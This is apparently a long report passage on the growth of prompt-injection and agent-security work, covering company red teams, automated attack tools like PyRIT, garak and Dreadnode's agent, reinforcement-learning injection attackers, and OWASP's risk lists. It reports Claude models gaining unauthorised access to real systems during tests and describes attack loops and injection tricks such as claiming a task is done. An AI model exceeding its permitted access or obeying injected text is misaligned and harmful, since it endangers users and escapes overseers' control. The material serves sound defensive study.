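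A job on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from AI, called for a similar balance of skills. The work concerned how future agents inside OpenAI might compromise the company. OpenAI required deep knowledge of security and modern infrastructure and the ability to build prototypes, but listed familiarity with the main parts of an AI system only as an advantage.

The team existed by the time these advertisements appeared, but work on prompt injection began earlier. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o mini shows that some of its researchers were working on the problem at least a year before the Agent Security advertisement. By 2025, security engineers could apply for a job with responsibility for agents in its title. An advertisement describes the candidate a company hopes for, and the person who gets the job may have a different background.

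### Hardening the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes security testing of Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used a language model trained to attack the agent, and the model found a new class of prompt injection. In one demonstration, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation.

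OpenAI used the successful attacks to train a new version of the agent, which it released to all Atlas users. Engineers also used records of the attacks to find where to improve monitoring, the model's safety instructions and the controls around the model. OpenAI says the attacker model found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside researchers' reports. It published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

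The work needed people with different expertise. Training one model to attack and another to resist takes a good knowledge of machine learning. People also had to understand the browser, decide which attacks would matter to users and change the controls around the agent. OpenAI doesn't say which of its teams did what, but a traditional red team probably didn't do all of this alone.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, told users that the company was investing heavily in automated red teaming, reinforcement learning and a fast response to new attacks (Fortune, 2025). Much of this work was model training, whereas a head of security at an older software company would rarely expect to protect a product by retraining part of it. OpenAI later sought an experienced offensive-security specialist to build agents (OpenAI, *Offensive Security Agent Engineer*), so it wanted security people to help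 write the software as well as attack products by hand.

### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

Anthropic's safety plan separates "Security", which means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, from "Safeguards", which means preventing dangerous use of them through its products or inside the company. A malicious email that hijacks a customer's agent could reasonably belong under either, because the attacker manipulates a model but does so through a product and uses the customer's permissions.

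Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that its security team began in early April 2026. Roughly 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded, skilled attackers. Its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing access rules and monitoring could not handle. The company was also adding computing infrastructure so quickly that a security team of fixed size would have fallen behind.

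Much of the resulting work at Anthropic was standard security engineering. The engineers reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services check each other's identity and added monitoring on individual machines. These measures would reduce the harm if someone hijacked one of Anthropic's internal agents, but the company doesn't present them as a defence against prompt injection.

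The transfer was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers therefore did not become permanent security specialists, although some presumably took useful habits back to their products. The transfer does show that a security team with enough support from management can borrow far more engineers than it could hire in a few months.

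Anthropic published the figure on 31 August, after disclosing that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in an outside company's environment. The April effort came before that disclosure and did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic says the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The product engineers had spent months securing Anthropic's own systems, but someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open in the outside environment.

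### What job advertisements can measure

A July 2026 study used job advertisements to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans. It covered about 1,080 open positions, roughly 670 at OpenAI and just over 400 at Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions*. Pierguido Iezzi, cybersecurity director at Zenita Group, explained the findings.

OpenAI's vacancies were concentrated in data centres for national governments, public-sector and defence partnerships, programming agents such as Codex, and trust and safety. Anthropic's were spread across AI research, applied research and security, with an emphasis on model behaviour and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Iezzi concluded that OpenAI was becoming a supplier of computing infrastructure, while Anthropic wanted to serve customers with heavy compliance requirements.

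The study's reasoning is sensible, since a company has to set aside money for each position it advertises. Iezzi acknowledges a major limit. The study offers no comparison with other companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI, because they publish and organise their vacancies too differently for his group to build a comparable set of advertisements.

Its results are even less useful for tracking prompt injection specialists. The reported findings don't count jobs that involve the attack, and "security" at an AI company might mean guarding a building, protecting model weights or testing an agent. Vacancies also measure how many people a company wants to add, not how many it has, so a stable team of 30 experts might advertise fewer jobs than a new team with no members.

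The number of job listings also changes quickly. In early August 2026, OpenAI listed 819 jobs, about 22 per cent more than the study had counted, though some of the difference may come from how the study selected or counted positions. Measuring how many security specialists had moved into AI would require staff records over several years.

Companies also buy this work from suppliers, whose employees would not appear in such a study. Scale AI's job advertisement *Strategic Projects Lead, Red Team* describes a group that creates attack data and runs tests, including for prompt injection, for leading model developers. The job, which paid $121,600 to $190,000, was to look after these customers. Scale AI wanted someone who could discuss adversarial machine learning with researchers, but penetration testing experience was one of several optional qualifications.

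### Seventeen interviews in China

Companies' accounts of their own red teams rarely mention arguments with managers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a less polished picture, based on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming generative AI in China. They included employees of technology companies, outside contractors, product managers with testing duties and university researchers. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had been doing this work for less than a year.

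The study is mainly about harmful content. Ren and colleagues required participants to have handled harmful AI output, and excluded two people who tested AI for textile factories because their work didn't deal with harm to users. The interviews are therefore poor evidence of how well Chinese companies handle prompt injection, but many of the organisational problems would also affect security testers.

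Even the purpose of the job varied. Contractors tended to say they stood in for hackers and looked for security flaws, while employees of technology companies talked more about evaluating how systems and people responded. One tester at a large social media company belonged to a team of four, each of whom checked a different set of assigned keywords. Their discussions stayed within those lists, so it is hard to see how they would have found a problem nobody had already written down.

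At many companies, the same people handled both attack and defence. One participant spent the day researching new threats, planning and running attacks, analysing the results and recommending improvements to other departments. Another described a team whose members attacked different parts of an app and then worked out how to fix the flaws they found. Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap partly to limited resources and partly to the need to keep adapting to generative AI.

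Testing often began only when the product was finished and about to be released. A tester could still report that an email assistant followed instructions from strangers, but the company might already have promised customers that the assistant would send mail on their behalf. Majumdar and colleagues made the same complaint about AI red teaming generally, and the interviews suggest it was fair for at least some companies.

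One contractor had a more direct conflict with management. His team made an AI system produce false reports of a weather disaster and added entertaining details. Managers first thought the reports might attract people to the product on social media, but they later became furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. He said of the managers, "They want the blue team to win", meaning the defenders.

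The study had 17 participants, so it can't establish how often managers do this. Early participants recommended others, which may have favoured people with complaints or with friends in similar jobs. But the study gives a concrete reason to distrust a company that merely announces it has a red team, because even a skilled team can achieve little if managers narrow its task, call it in too late or dislike what it finds.

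### A separate team or a specialist in each product team

A separate red team lets a company share a few experts across many products. Kumar and colleagues had found that few organisations knew much about adversarial machine learning, so hardly any could have put an expert in every product team. A central team also sees the same mistake in different products. Fabian and Crisp recommend repeating earlier tests whenever the team learns a new technique, which is much easier if the same people ran the original tests.

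Testers' independence depends at least as much on whether they can refuse an order to stop, or take their findings to someone more senior, as on whether they are separate from product teams. The usual argument for separation is that an engineer facing a release deadline has good reason to stop looking for flaws. But the Chinese contractor worked for an outside firm, which should have made him more independent than most testers, and managers could still order his team to stop.

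The main weakness of a central team is that it can't follow every product closely. At about two systems a week, Microsoft's team might test a product thoroughly once and then not return for a long time. Meanwhile, the product's developers may connect a new tool or switch models, and either change can make the old results useless. A specialist on the product team would hear about such changes in advance.

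Involving security engineers early is more valuable for prompt injection than for many other flaws. A developer can often add a missing permission check to a finished site in an afternoon. But if a tester finds that an agent has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages, fixing the problem may require redesigning the product. A security engineer who attends design meetings can ask, before anyone writes the code, whether the agent needs all three.

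Specialists in product teams may agree too readily with colleagues they see every day, and they seldom have time to study attacks on other products. A small product team may not need someone who can train an attacker model. NVIDIA's arrangement, with security and machine-learning people on the same or neighbouring teams, would be hard to reproduce for every product.

Google made a sensible compromise in 2023 by having product engineers test how their own systems handled bad prompts while the AI Red Team simulated complete attacks and brought in new research. For agents, a company would do well to add a security specialist who helps product teams set permissions at the design stage. None of these companies has published a comparison of the arrangements, such as how long each takes to get a serious flaw fixed, so the case for this compromise rests more on how prompt injection works than on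 results.

Under any arrangement, someone has to be able to insist on a repair. Anthropic ran into this problem in spring 2026 with the simulated tasks it uses to train models. Its automated monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Its wider security effort made problems harder for product teams to ignore, because their engineers could not return to building features until they met the exit criteria.

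## Automated attack tools and the work left to people

Typing every prompt by hand is slow, and Microsoft's AI Red Team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Its members wrote short scripts for individual tests and over time turned them into the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, or PyRIT, which Microsoft released as open-source software. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that the team had used the toolkit in more than 100 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the change as a move from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation, and add that testing at scale helps a team estimate how often a failure occurs.

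### One cycle of an automated attack

PyRIT's developers demonstrated it on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game has ten levels, each better protected than the last. One cycle of the attack goes like this:

1. A person writes the goal in plain English, in this case to get the password without asking for it directly.
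2. An attacker model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes a message to the chatbot. A converter can then translate the message, encode it or change its tone.
3. The program sends the message and stores it with the reply. To test indirect injection, it could instead send an email or add text to a web page that the target will read.
4. A scorer, which here is also a language model, reads the reply and decides whether it contains a password.
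5. If it doesn't, the attacker model reads the conversation so far and writes a new message.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four levels of the game. Their transcripts show why people still need to check the scores. In one conversation, the chatbot gave a password with one wrong letter, and the scorer marked it as a success. In another, the scorer accepted a list of the password's letters that left out a repeated T. A human player would have found both mistakes by typing in the answers.

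NVIDIA's garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, relies more on a library of known attacks. Leon Derczynski and Nanna Inie, who co-wrote garak, had helped interview the 28 people who were attacking language models around the time ChatGPT appeared. They had learned their methods mainly from Twitter and Discord. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that such methods are hard to repeat and depend entirely on the skill of the person using them.

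Garak's design follows tools that penetration testers already knew. The network scanner Nmap sends packets to machines and works out from the responses what they are running. Similarly, garak's "probes" send prompts to a model and its "detectors" examine the replies. Anyone can add a probe for a newly published attack, as security researchers have long added working exploits to Metasploit, a shared collection. Another part of garak makes small changes to prompts, such as paraphrasing or encoding them, a technique taken from fuzzing.

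Some of the probes copy attacks that people first found by hand. One is based on Rehberger's image-link attack on Bing Chat, and another on Goodside's work on instructions written in invisible characters. Testers can now try these attacks without having read the original work.

The parts of the library that deal with unpredictable text came from machine learning. Some detectors only look for keywords, and like old antivirus signatures they miss anything nobody has described in advance. Others are classifiers trained to recognise toxic or misleading replies. The library also includes attacks that use gradients, and a small attacker model trained on conversations in which people had provoked a chatbot into toxic language. The attacker model got toxic replies 2.9 per cent of the time from GPT-4 and 26.7 per cent of the time from OPT, an older open model.

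PyRIT is similarly divided. Penetration testers would recognize its methods for disguising text and keeping records, while its attacker model and scorer come from machine learning.

Derczynski and colleagues designed garak to support human assessment and don't want people to treat its results as a benchmark, because the same reply may be a serious failure in one product and harmless in another. The tool also doesn't check for problems in the wider system, such as missing access controls, so it would not have found the outdated video program that Microsoft's testers exploited.

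Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models shows how a team might combine automated and manual testing. Over six weeks, the red team prepared hundreds of prompts and tested the models for 15 kinds of harm. The automated tool PyRIT sent prompts in bulk, scored the replies and held whole conversations in the role of an unskilled attacker. The testers imitated more skilled attackers by hand, leading the models towards harmful answers over several messages. After several rounds of testing and retraining, harmful replies became less common in every category.

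### One operator, 674 attacks

PyRIT and garak save a lot of typing, but people still have to choose the attacks, set them up and interpret the output. In 2026 the security company Dreadnode gave much of that work to an agent. One of the agent's developers, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, had helped create PyRIT at Microsoft, and another, Will Pearce, had worked on NVIDIA's AI Red Team.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama Scout by an AI agent. The operator told the agent in ordinary language what to test and wrote no code. The agent chose among more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, wrote the programs, ran them and sorted the results. It pursued 68 goals with 674 attacks, which took about three hours and 7,727 individual trials. The paper reports a success rate of about 85 per cent.

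The 85 per cent success rate depends on a generous definition of success. It matches the 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the results list only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5 per cent), along with 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The full and partial jailbreaks add up to 421, exactly the number of findings rated medium or higher. The other 152 findings were rated low, and the numbers fit only if the results also count them as refusals.

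Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Dheekonda explained the choice of Kimi in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, saying that models with stricter safety training sometimes refuse to help with a legitimate test because its goal looks harmful. An operator can correct the agent's labels, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone checked them in this test.

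Llama Scout was also a fairly easy target. Meta released it in April 2025, about a year before Dreadnode's paper. Help Net Security calls it a mid-size open model and considers results from it weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026. The goals concerned harmful content and bias, so the test measured jailbreaking. The agent can also run prompt injection attacks, but this case study doesn't show how well it would hijack an email assistant.

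Dreadnode published some of the model's dangerous replies, including attack code and instructions involving chemicals, without first coordinating disclosure with Meta. Dheekonda said the work was mainly for awareness and research, and that the techniques were already public. But penetration testers normally tell the vendor first, and he hadn't checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks.

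The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is plausible for setting up and running tests, but Dreadnode didn't time human experts on the same job. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would take days. They also cite an earlier study, which Pearce and Landers co-wrote, of 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. People who write a program to solve a challenge may be more skilled or persistent than those who type each attempt by hand, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

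### More attacks, weaker defence

A large number of successful attacks can mislead even if every one of them is real. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues) studied this problem in November 2026 with two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections.

For each practice task, the attacker model writes a group of injections. A program places each one in the material that a simulated agent reads, then gives it a reward of 1 if the agent does what the attack was meant to make it do and 0 if not. The program scores each injection by subtracting the group's average reward from the injection's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 injections succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the attacker model more likely to write the high-scoring injections.

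He and colleagues used both tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282, although it made twice as many attempts.

The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding each copy for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen in training and compared the worst results. The best of the three methods hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 of 40.

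He and his colleagues think repetition is part of the explanation. An attacker model might learn that it can often fool the agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished. The basic reward is the same whether the trick is new or the model has used it a thousand times, so the easiest way to get more reward is to repeat it in other tasks. Thousands of successful attacks may then reveal only a few weaknesses, and a bug-bounty programme would close most of them as duplicates. An agent trained on these attacks may learn to resist those few tricks but remain vulnerable to others.

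Both tools had features meant to encourage varied attacks, but these features measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their attacker could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewarded less predictable wording but greatly reduced that reward once enough attacks succeeded.

To look past the wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They grouped the descriptions into basic techniques and tested how well each tool's techniques explained attacks that neither tool had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving early and sometimes fell. Another language model gave these scores, and nobody had checked them against human judgements.

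### How much 40 cases can show

The 40 cases were deliberately hard. He and colleagues chose them from cases where simple attacks had already hijacked an untrained Qwen3-4B, because each stronger attack could need around 250 attempts per case. The results therefore don't estimate how often an attacker would succeed in general.

Forty cases is also a small sample. If the two copies were equally resistant, a standard statistical test gives roughly an 11 per cent chance of a gap at least as large as 19 against 11. This figure is only a rough guide, because the test is meant for separate samples and both copies faced the same 40 cases. Training the same model again could also produce a somewhat different result.

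The researchers made the same comparison in three other settings, with a different model, a different training method or both. The larger collection did worse in two settings, by one case and two cases, and better in the third, by one case. The study is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's attacks generally produce worse defences, but much better evidence that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence.

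A larger number of attacks isn't harmful in itself either. He and colleagues built their own attack tool, which gives an extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique that earlier ones didn't. It produced 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, the largest collection for that model, and the copy trained on them in the same way could be hijacked in only 8 of the 40 cases.

The complete system, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Across three models, attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded in at most 4 of the 40 cases. The hardened Qwen3-4B also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 64.95 per cent against 61.86 per cent. But the attackers were small models that were not told how PIPETTE worked. Attacks on MELON were considerably more successful when the attackers knew its design,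 and the same might be true of PIPETTE.

### Attackers trained by AI companies

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker model that helped harden its Atlas browser, but published no success rates showing how much the agent improved. He and colleagues also cite Google, Meta and Microsoft as companies that combine automated attacks with retraining.

Academic results show that an attacker trained with reinforcement learning can beat a commercial model. *PISmith* (2026) reports a 95 per cent success rate against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model with some training against prompt injection, using no more than ten tries per case. Every fixed attack in the same comparison failed. Reinforcement learning is therefore useful for testing whether a model is vulnerable, even if the attacks it produces turn out to be poor training material.

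Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, suggests asking a vendor that boasts of thousands of successful attacks how many were repeats of the same one. A useful answer would also include how well the retrained agent resisted attacks from a different source. Without those two figures, a customer can't tell whether OpenAI's method, or anyone else's, has the problem that He and colleagues found.

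Companies may be able to avoid some of the repetition by working in rounds. In the PIPETTE study, each tool attacked a model that never changed, so an old trick kept working. If a company retrains the agent and then attacks the new version, a trick the agent has learned to resist no longer earns a reward. He and colleagues didn't test this, and they warn that an attacker may succeed too rarely against a hardened agent to learn much.

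### Choosing, judging and inventing

Dreadnode's agent chose the attack methods, but its 68 goals came from lists the company had already prepared, so somebody had to decide that those harms were worth testing. When a company tests its own email assistant, that decision depends on whose mail the assistant reads, what it can send and what an attacker would gain, and a general list of harmful requests doesn't include that information.

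Judging harm is also difficult to automate. The agent gave its top score of 1.0 to both a complete ransomware program and a software engineering job advertisement that used gendered language. The score measures how fully the model did what the attacker wanted. A fixed rule then combines the score with the type of harm to set the severity. The agent produced 232 "critical" findings this way in an afternoon. A company can't fix them all at once, so someone who knows the product has to decide which could hurt a customer.

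Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better than the agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and attacks on new kinds of systems. This is his professional opinion, since Dreadnode hasn't formally compared the two, but it goes against his commercial interest. It is also consistent with the results of the contest in which human attackers together beat every challenge and a search program did not.

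Of these jobs, finding new attacks is probably the most likely to be automated. OpenAI says its automated attacker has already found strategies that people missed, and He and colleagues showed that a tool can earn rewards for trying unfamiliar techniques. But people set the goals for both tools and built the environments they worked in. It took someone like Rehberger to notice that a picture in a chat window could carry data out, when nobody had listed pictures as something to test.

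Bounty hunters have begun to automate their work too. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) describe a bot that found 126 bugs in five months. According to PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, programmes had accepted or were still assessing 77 of the reports, and had closed 35 as duplicates and 14 as informational or not applicable. The bugs that Thacker and JD highlight are mostly familiar web flaws, such as account takeovers and leaked customer data, so the bot's record is little evidence of how well it finds prompt injections.

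Thacker and JD still had to check their bot's findings and keep it logged in to websites. About 80 per cent of its raw findings were false, so they added another agent whose only job was to disprove findings. That cut the false share to about 60 per cent, which meant a person looking for one real bug had to check two or three findings instead of five. At one point the bot used 80 per cent of its tokens trying to log in. The two hunters set aside a physical computer to keep it logged in, and the bot then began to reach the parts of sites where the more serious flaws were.

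Other bug hunters are also using more AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share of submissions to its WordPress bounty programme involving "some form of AI" rose from 16 per cent to about 66 per cent in a few months. The figures depend on what researchers chose to disclose, and the phrase could cover anything from a bot like Thacker's to a single question to a chatbot.

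An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine by someone at HackerOne argues that human work is moving to unusual flaws and to deciding what to fix. Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's bounty platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 per cent more than a year earlier, although easy findings now pay less. HackerOne has an interest in saying companies still need its researchers, and the payments could include money for bugs that bots found. The platform has started giving priority to people with a record of valid reports, because plausible but unchecked submissions were taking too much of its triagers' time. A newcomer's first report of a real flaw may now wait longer.

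## How long it took the field to organise

Ramp-up lag is the time between the first report of a problem and the point when there are people, teams and methods able to work on it. For prompt injection, the count usually starts in September 2022, when the flaw became public through Goodside's examples and Willison's name for the attack. The end point is harder to pick because a field forms gradually, so it makes more sense to count the months to several milestones, such as the first conference talks or the first shared list of risks.

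Microsoft had employed an AI red team since 2018, and Preamble was already in business when it emailed OpenAI in May 2022, before the flaw was public. Other milestones followed within about a year of the flaw becoming public. OWASP (2023) dated version 1.0 of its list of risks for language-model applications 1 August 2023, and Paganini (2023) reported the release two days later in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*. Rehberger presented his attacks at a security conference that month, and Microsoft started paying for flaws in Bing Chat in October.

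Specialised work on agents took much longer to appear. OpenAI was advertising jobs on its Agent Security team by September 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the release of OWASP's separate list for agents that December. In March 2026, OWASP named five start-ups, all former sponsors, that larger security companies had bought (OWASP, 2026).

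The table gives the lag in calendar months from three starting points: Preamble's report in May 2022, the public naming in September 2022, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's plugins in March 2023.

| Milestone | Date | From May 2022 | From September 2022 | From March 2023 | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company AI red team | 2018 | none | none | none | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
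| Start-up working on the flaw | by May 2022 | none | none | none | Preamble |
| Security-conference talks | August 2023 | 15 | 11 | 5 | Rehberger's slides |
| Shared list of vulnerabilities | August 2023 | 15 | 11 | 5 | OWASP |
| Paid bounty scope for AI flaws | October 2023 | 17 | 13 | 7 | ITPro |
| Named agent-security team at an AI laboratory | by September 2025 | 40 | 36 | 30 | OpenAI's job advertisement |
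| Shared list for agents | December 2025 | 43 | 39 | 33 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
| Five start-ups sold to security companies | by March 2026 | 46 | 42 | 36 | OWASP |
| Professional certification | no clear first | – | – | – | – |

Several of these figures are upper limits, because somebody may have given a talk at a small event earlier in 2023, and OpenAI's team existed before the advertisement appeared.

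Certification can't be usefully dated, because any training company can issue a certificate and it isn't obvious which should count as the first. When OpenAI wanted somebody to attack its agents, it asked for years of red-team work or equivalent achievements. OWASP announced a scheme with "recognition, certification" alongside its agent list, 39 months after prompt injection was named, but the scheme was for organisations that put the list into practice, not individual testers.

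Counting from Preamble's email adds four months to each lag, and counting from the plugins subtracts six. This makes a big difference to the 2023 milestones. The first list came 15 months after the email but five months after the plugins, so the response can look slow or quick depending on the starting date. The later figures change much less in proportion.

But agents may have arrived later than plugins did. In October 2024 Anthropic had a new demonstration product in which Claude operated a desktop computer. OpenAI's agent-security team appeared at most 11 months later and OWASP's agent list 14 months later, roughly the same delay as between the naming of prompt injection and the 2023 milestones. The three-year lags in the table may therefore reflect when companies began to sell capable agents more than how slowly security people responded to them.

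Counting firsts also makes any field seem to have organised faster than it did, because one person can produce a first alone. The OWASP list was nearly one person's work.

### A weekend's draft

In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson was chief product officer at Contrast Security, an application-security company. He recalls in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on the subject, that he found a fair amount of research on AI security in general but little organised work on language models. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and used ChatGPT to summarise them. Then he gave it some entries from OWASP's list of web risks and asked it to draft a top ten for language models in the same format.

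Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, Contrast's chief technology officer and a founder of OWASP, who had written the original web list. Wilson didn't mention that a machine had written most of what he sent. Williams encouraged him to go on. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Wilson produced version 0.1 alone over one weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May.

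The work grew quickly after that. Infosecurity Magazine counted 15 core members, over 100 active contributors and more than 400 people in the wider group. In version 1.1, published that October, OWASP (2023) gave slightly higher figures of nearly 500 experts and over 125 active contributors. They came from AI companies, security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. OWASP didn't say how many came from each, so the totals don't show whether security people outnumbered machine-learning people.

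The contributors spent a month suggesting vulnerabilities and wrote up 43 of them. They cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. A sub-team then examined each entry before the public commented on it. According to the release candidate, version 0.9, each sub-team had at least 12 experts and its examination was rigorous (OWASP, 2023). Ten separate teams of that size would need at least 120 people, close to the total number of active contributors, so either nearly all of them worked on an entry or some worked on several.

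To rank the entries, the team considered how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people used language models. John Sotiropoulos, a core member and a security architect at the software company Kainos, told the magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugins came seventh, since an application without plugins doesn't have the problem.

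The list drew heavily on people who had entered the field early. Of the 12 references under prompt injection in version 1.1, three are to Rehberger's blog and three to work by Greshake. The next entry, on handling a model's output carelessly, cites Samoilenko's post about the image link in ChatGPT. When version 1.1 came out, Greshake's paper was eight months old and Samoilenko's post about six.

The advice came mostly from application security. OWASP said there was no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection inside the model, and told developers to limit the model's permissions, get the user's approval before risky actions, and treat the model as an untrusted user. US health officials cited version 0.5 in an advisory that July, before the text was finished.

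### The list for agents

The core team expected to publish version 2.0 early in 2024, but the next edition came out that November, when OWASP also introduced paid sponsorship. That edition had an entry on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Some contributors thought agents needed a separate list.

Sotiropoulos chaired the new list. Keren Katz, who managed AI security at Tenable, led it with him, and Ron Del Rosario helped lead the wider project on agents. Their group had been publishing since February 2025, first a catalogue of threats and countermeasures and then guides for developers. OWASP (2025) described the list as the result of more than a year's work, with input from over 100 people. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote of "hundreds" of contributors and thousands of comments, but they may have counted people who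 only commented on a draft.

Slides by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, list a core team of nine and an outside review board of 11. The board included Apostol Vassilev, who had led NIST's work on a vocabulary for adversarial machine learning; Pete Bryan of Microsoft's AI Red Team; and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. This meant people from both fields were checking the same document. The public consultation also brought in organisations that use and have to defend agents, including Airbus and JPMorgan.

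The leaders say they chose the ten risks using real incidents and expert review, and they don't mention voting rounds like those in 2023. The first risk is "agent goal hijack", and their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending a malicious email, without the victim clicking anything.

The leaders wrote that "these are not theoretical risks". That is well supported for six of the ten risks, since their announcement names an incident for each. It names none for the other four, which are the misuse of credentials, forged messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to the next, and people's misplaced trust in an agent's explanations. The slides illustrate these four with scenarios. The list is therefore partly a forecast, which is a sensible way to warn developers about a new technology.

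Katz said that protecting a company from attacks on agents takes "strong security intuition" and a deep understanding of how agents work. OpenAI asked for much the same combination in its job advertisements that year.

### Ranking by vote and by incident

The third edition of the original list, which OWASP (2026) dates 3 August 2026, was the first to use incident data in the ranking. According to ReversingLabs, a security company, Wilson's team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for classifiers to sort them by type. The contributors' vote still made up three-quarters of each entry's score, and the incident data made up one-quarter.

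The vote again put prompt injection first on OWASP's list of LLM risks. It would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says few clean cases reach a public database because security teams fight the attack so hard.

That may be part of it, but the count would look the same if criminals seldom used the attack, as Google's search of the public web suggested. Databases might also record an injection by its result, such as a leak of private data, which ranked second. Many of the voters presumably work on prompt injection, so they would be likely to rate it highly. The incident data mainly shows how much of the ranking still rests on professional judgement three years after the first list.

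The two kinds of evidence matched more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. In comments OWASP (2026) published in September, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, called it the risk on which expert opinion and the record match most clearly. It supports limiting what a fooled model can reach, which application-security engineers had recommended since 2023.

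The project's LinkedIn membership grew from 25,000 in March 2026 to 30,000 in September. Joining takes a few seconds, so the number measures interest rather than skill. *Securing the LLM Stack*, an IEEE event listing, gives a more useful figure of over 600 contributors in 18 countries.

### Start-ups and their buyers

In March 2026, OWASP listed five purchases, all by well-known companies. Check Point, an old firewall company, bought Lakera, which had made the Gandalf password game. CrowdStrike bought Pangea and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security; both buyers made their names protecting laptops and servers from malware. Zscaler, which filters companies' internet traffic, bought SPLX, and F5, which manages and protects traffic to websites, bought Calypso AI.

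OWASP presented the sales as a sign of its own "foundational role" in shaping the market. A simpler explanation is that the buyers' customers had started using AI and wanted protection from a supplier they already had. The work requires knowledge of both security and language models, and for a large security company, buying a team that had both was probably faster than training its own engineers in language models. A tool that checks prompts also fits easily beside one that checks web traffic, since both inspect what passes between a user and a service.

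After a sale, a start-up's staff could move from a small specialist firm to a department of a general security company. That spreads their knowledge to more customers but makes the specialists harder to count. A list of sales also doesn't show where the founders trained, so it can't establish whether Preamble's mix of security and machine-learning people was typical.

The acquisitions are also weak evidence that anyone had solved the problem. Buyers pay for customers, staff and a place in a growing market, and a detector that misses some attacks can still sell well. Willison's objection to filters still applies after a larger company buys the maker of one.

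The market for agent security was still young enough to attract new start-ups after the first group had found buyers. OWASP's new sponsors in March included NeuralTrust, Straiker and Capsule, which all work on agent security, and F5, which had already bought a start-up. Evoke Security joined in September. Its chief executive, Jason Rebholz, recalled that OWASP's research was one of the only resources available when he first looked into securing agents.

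### SQL injection took longer

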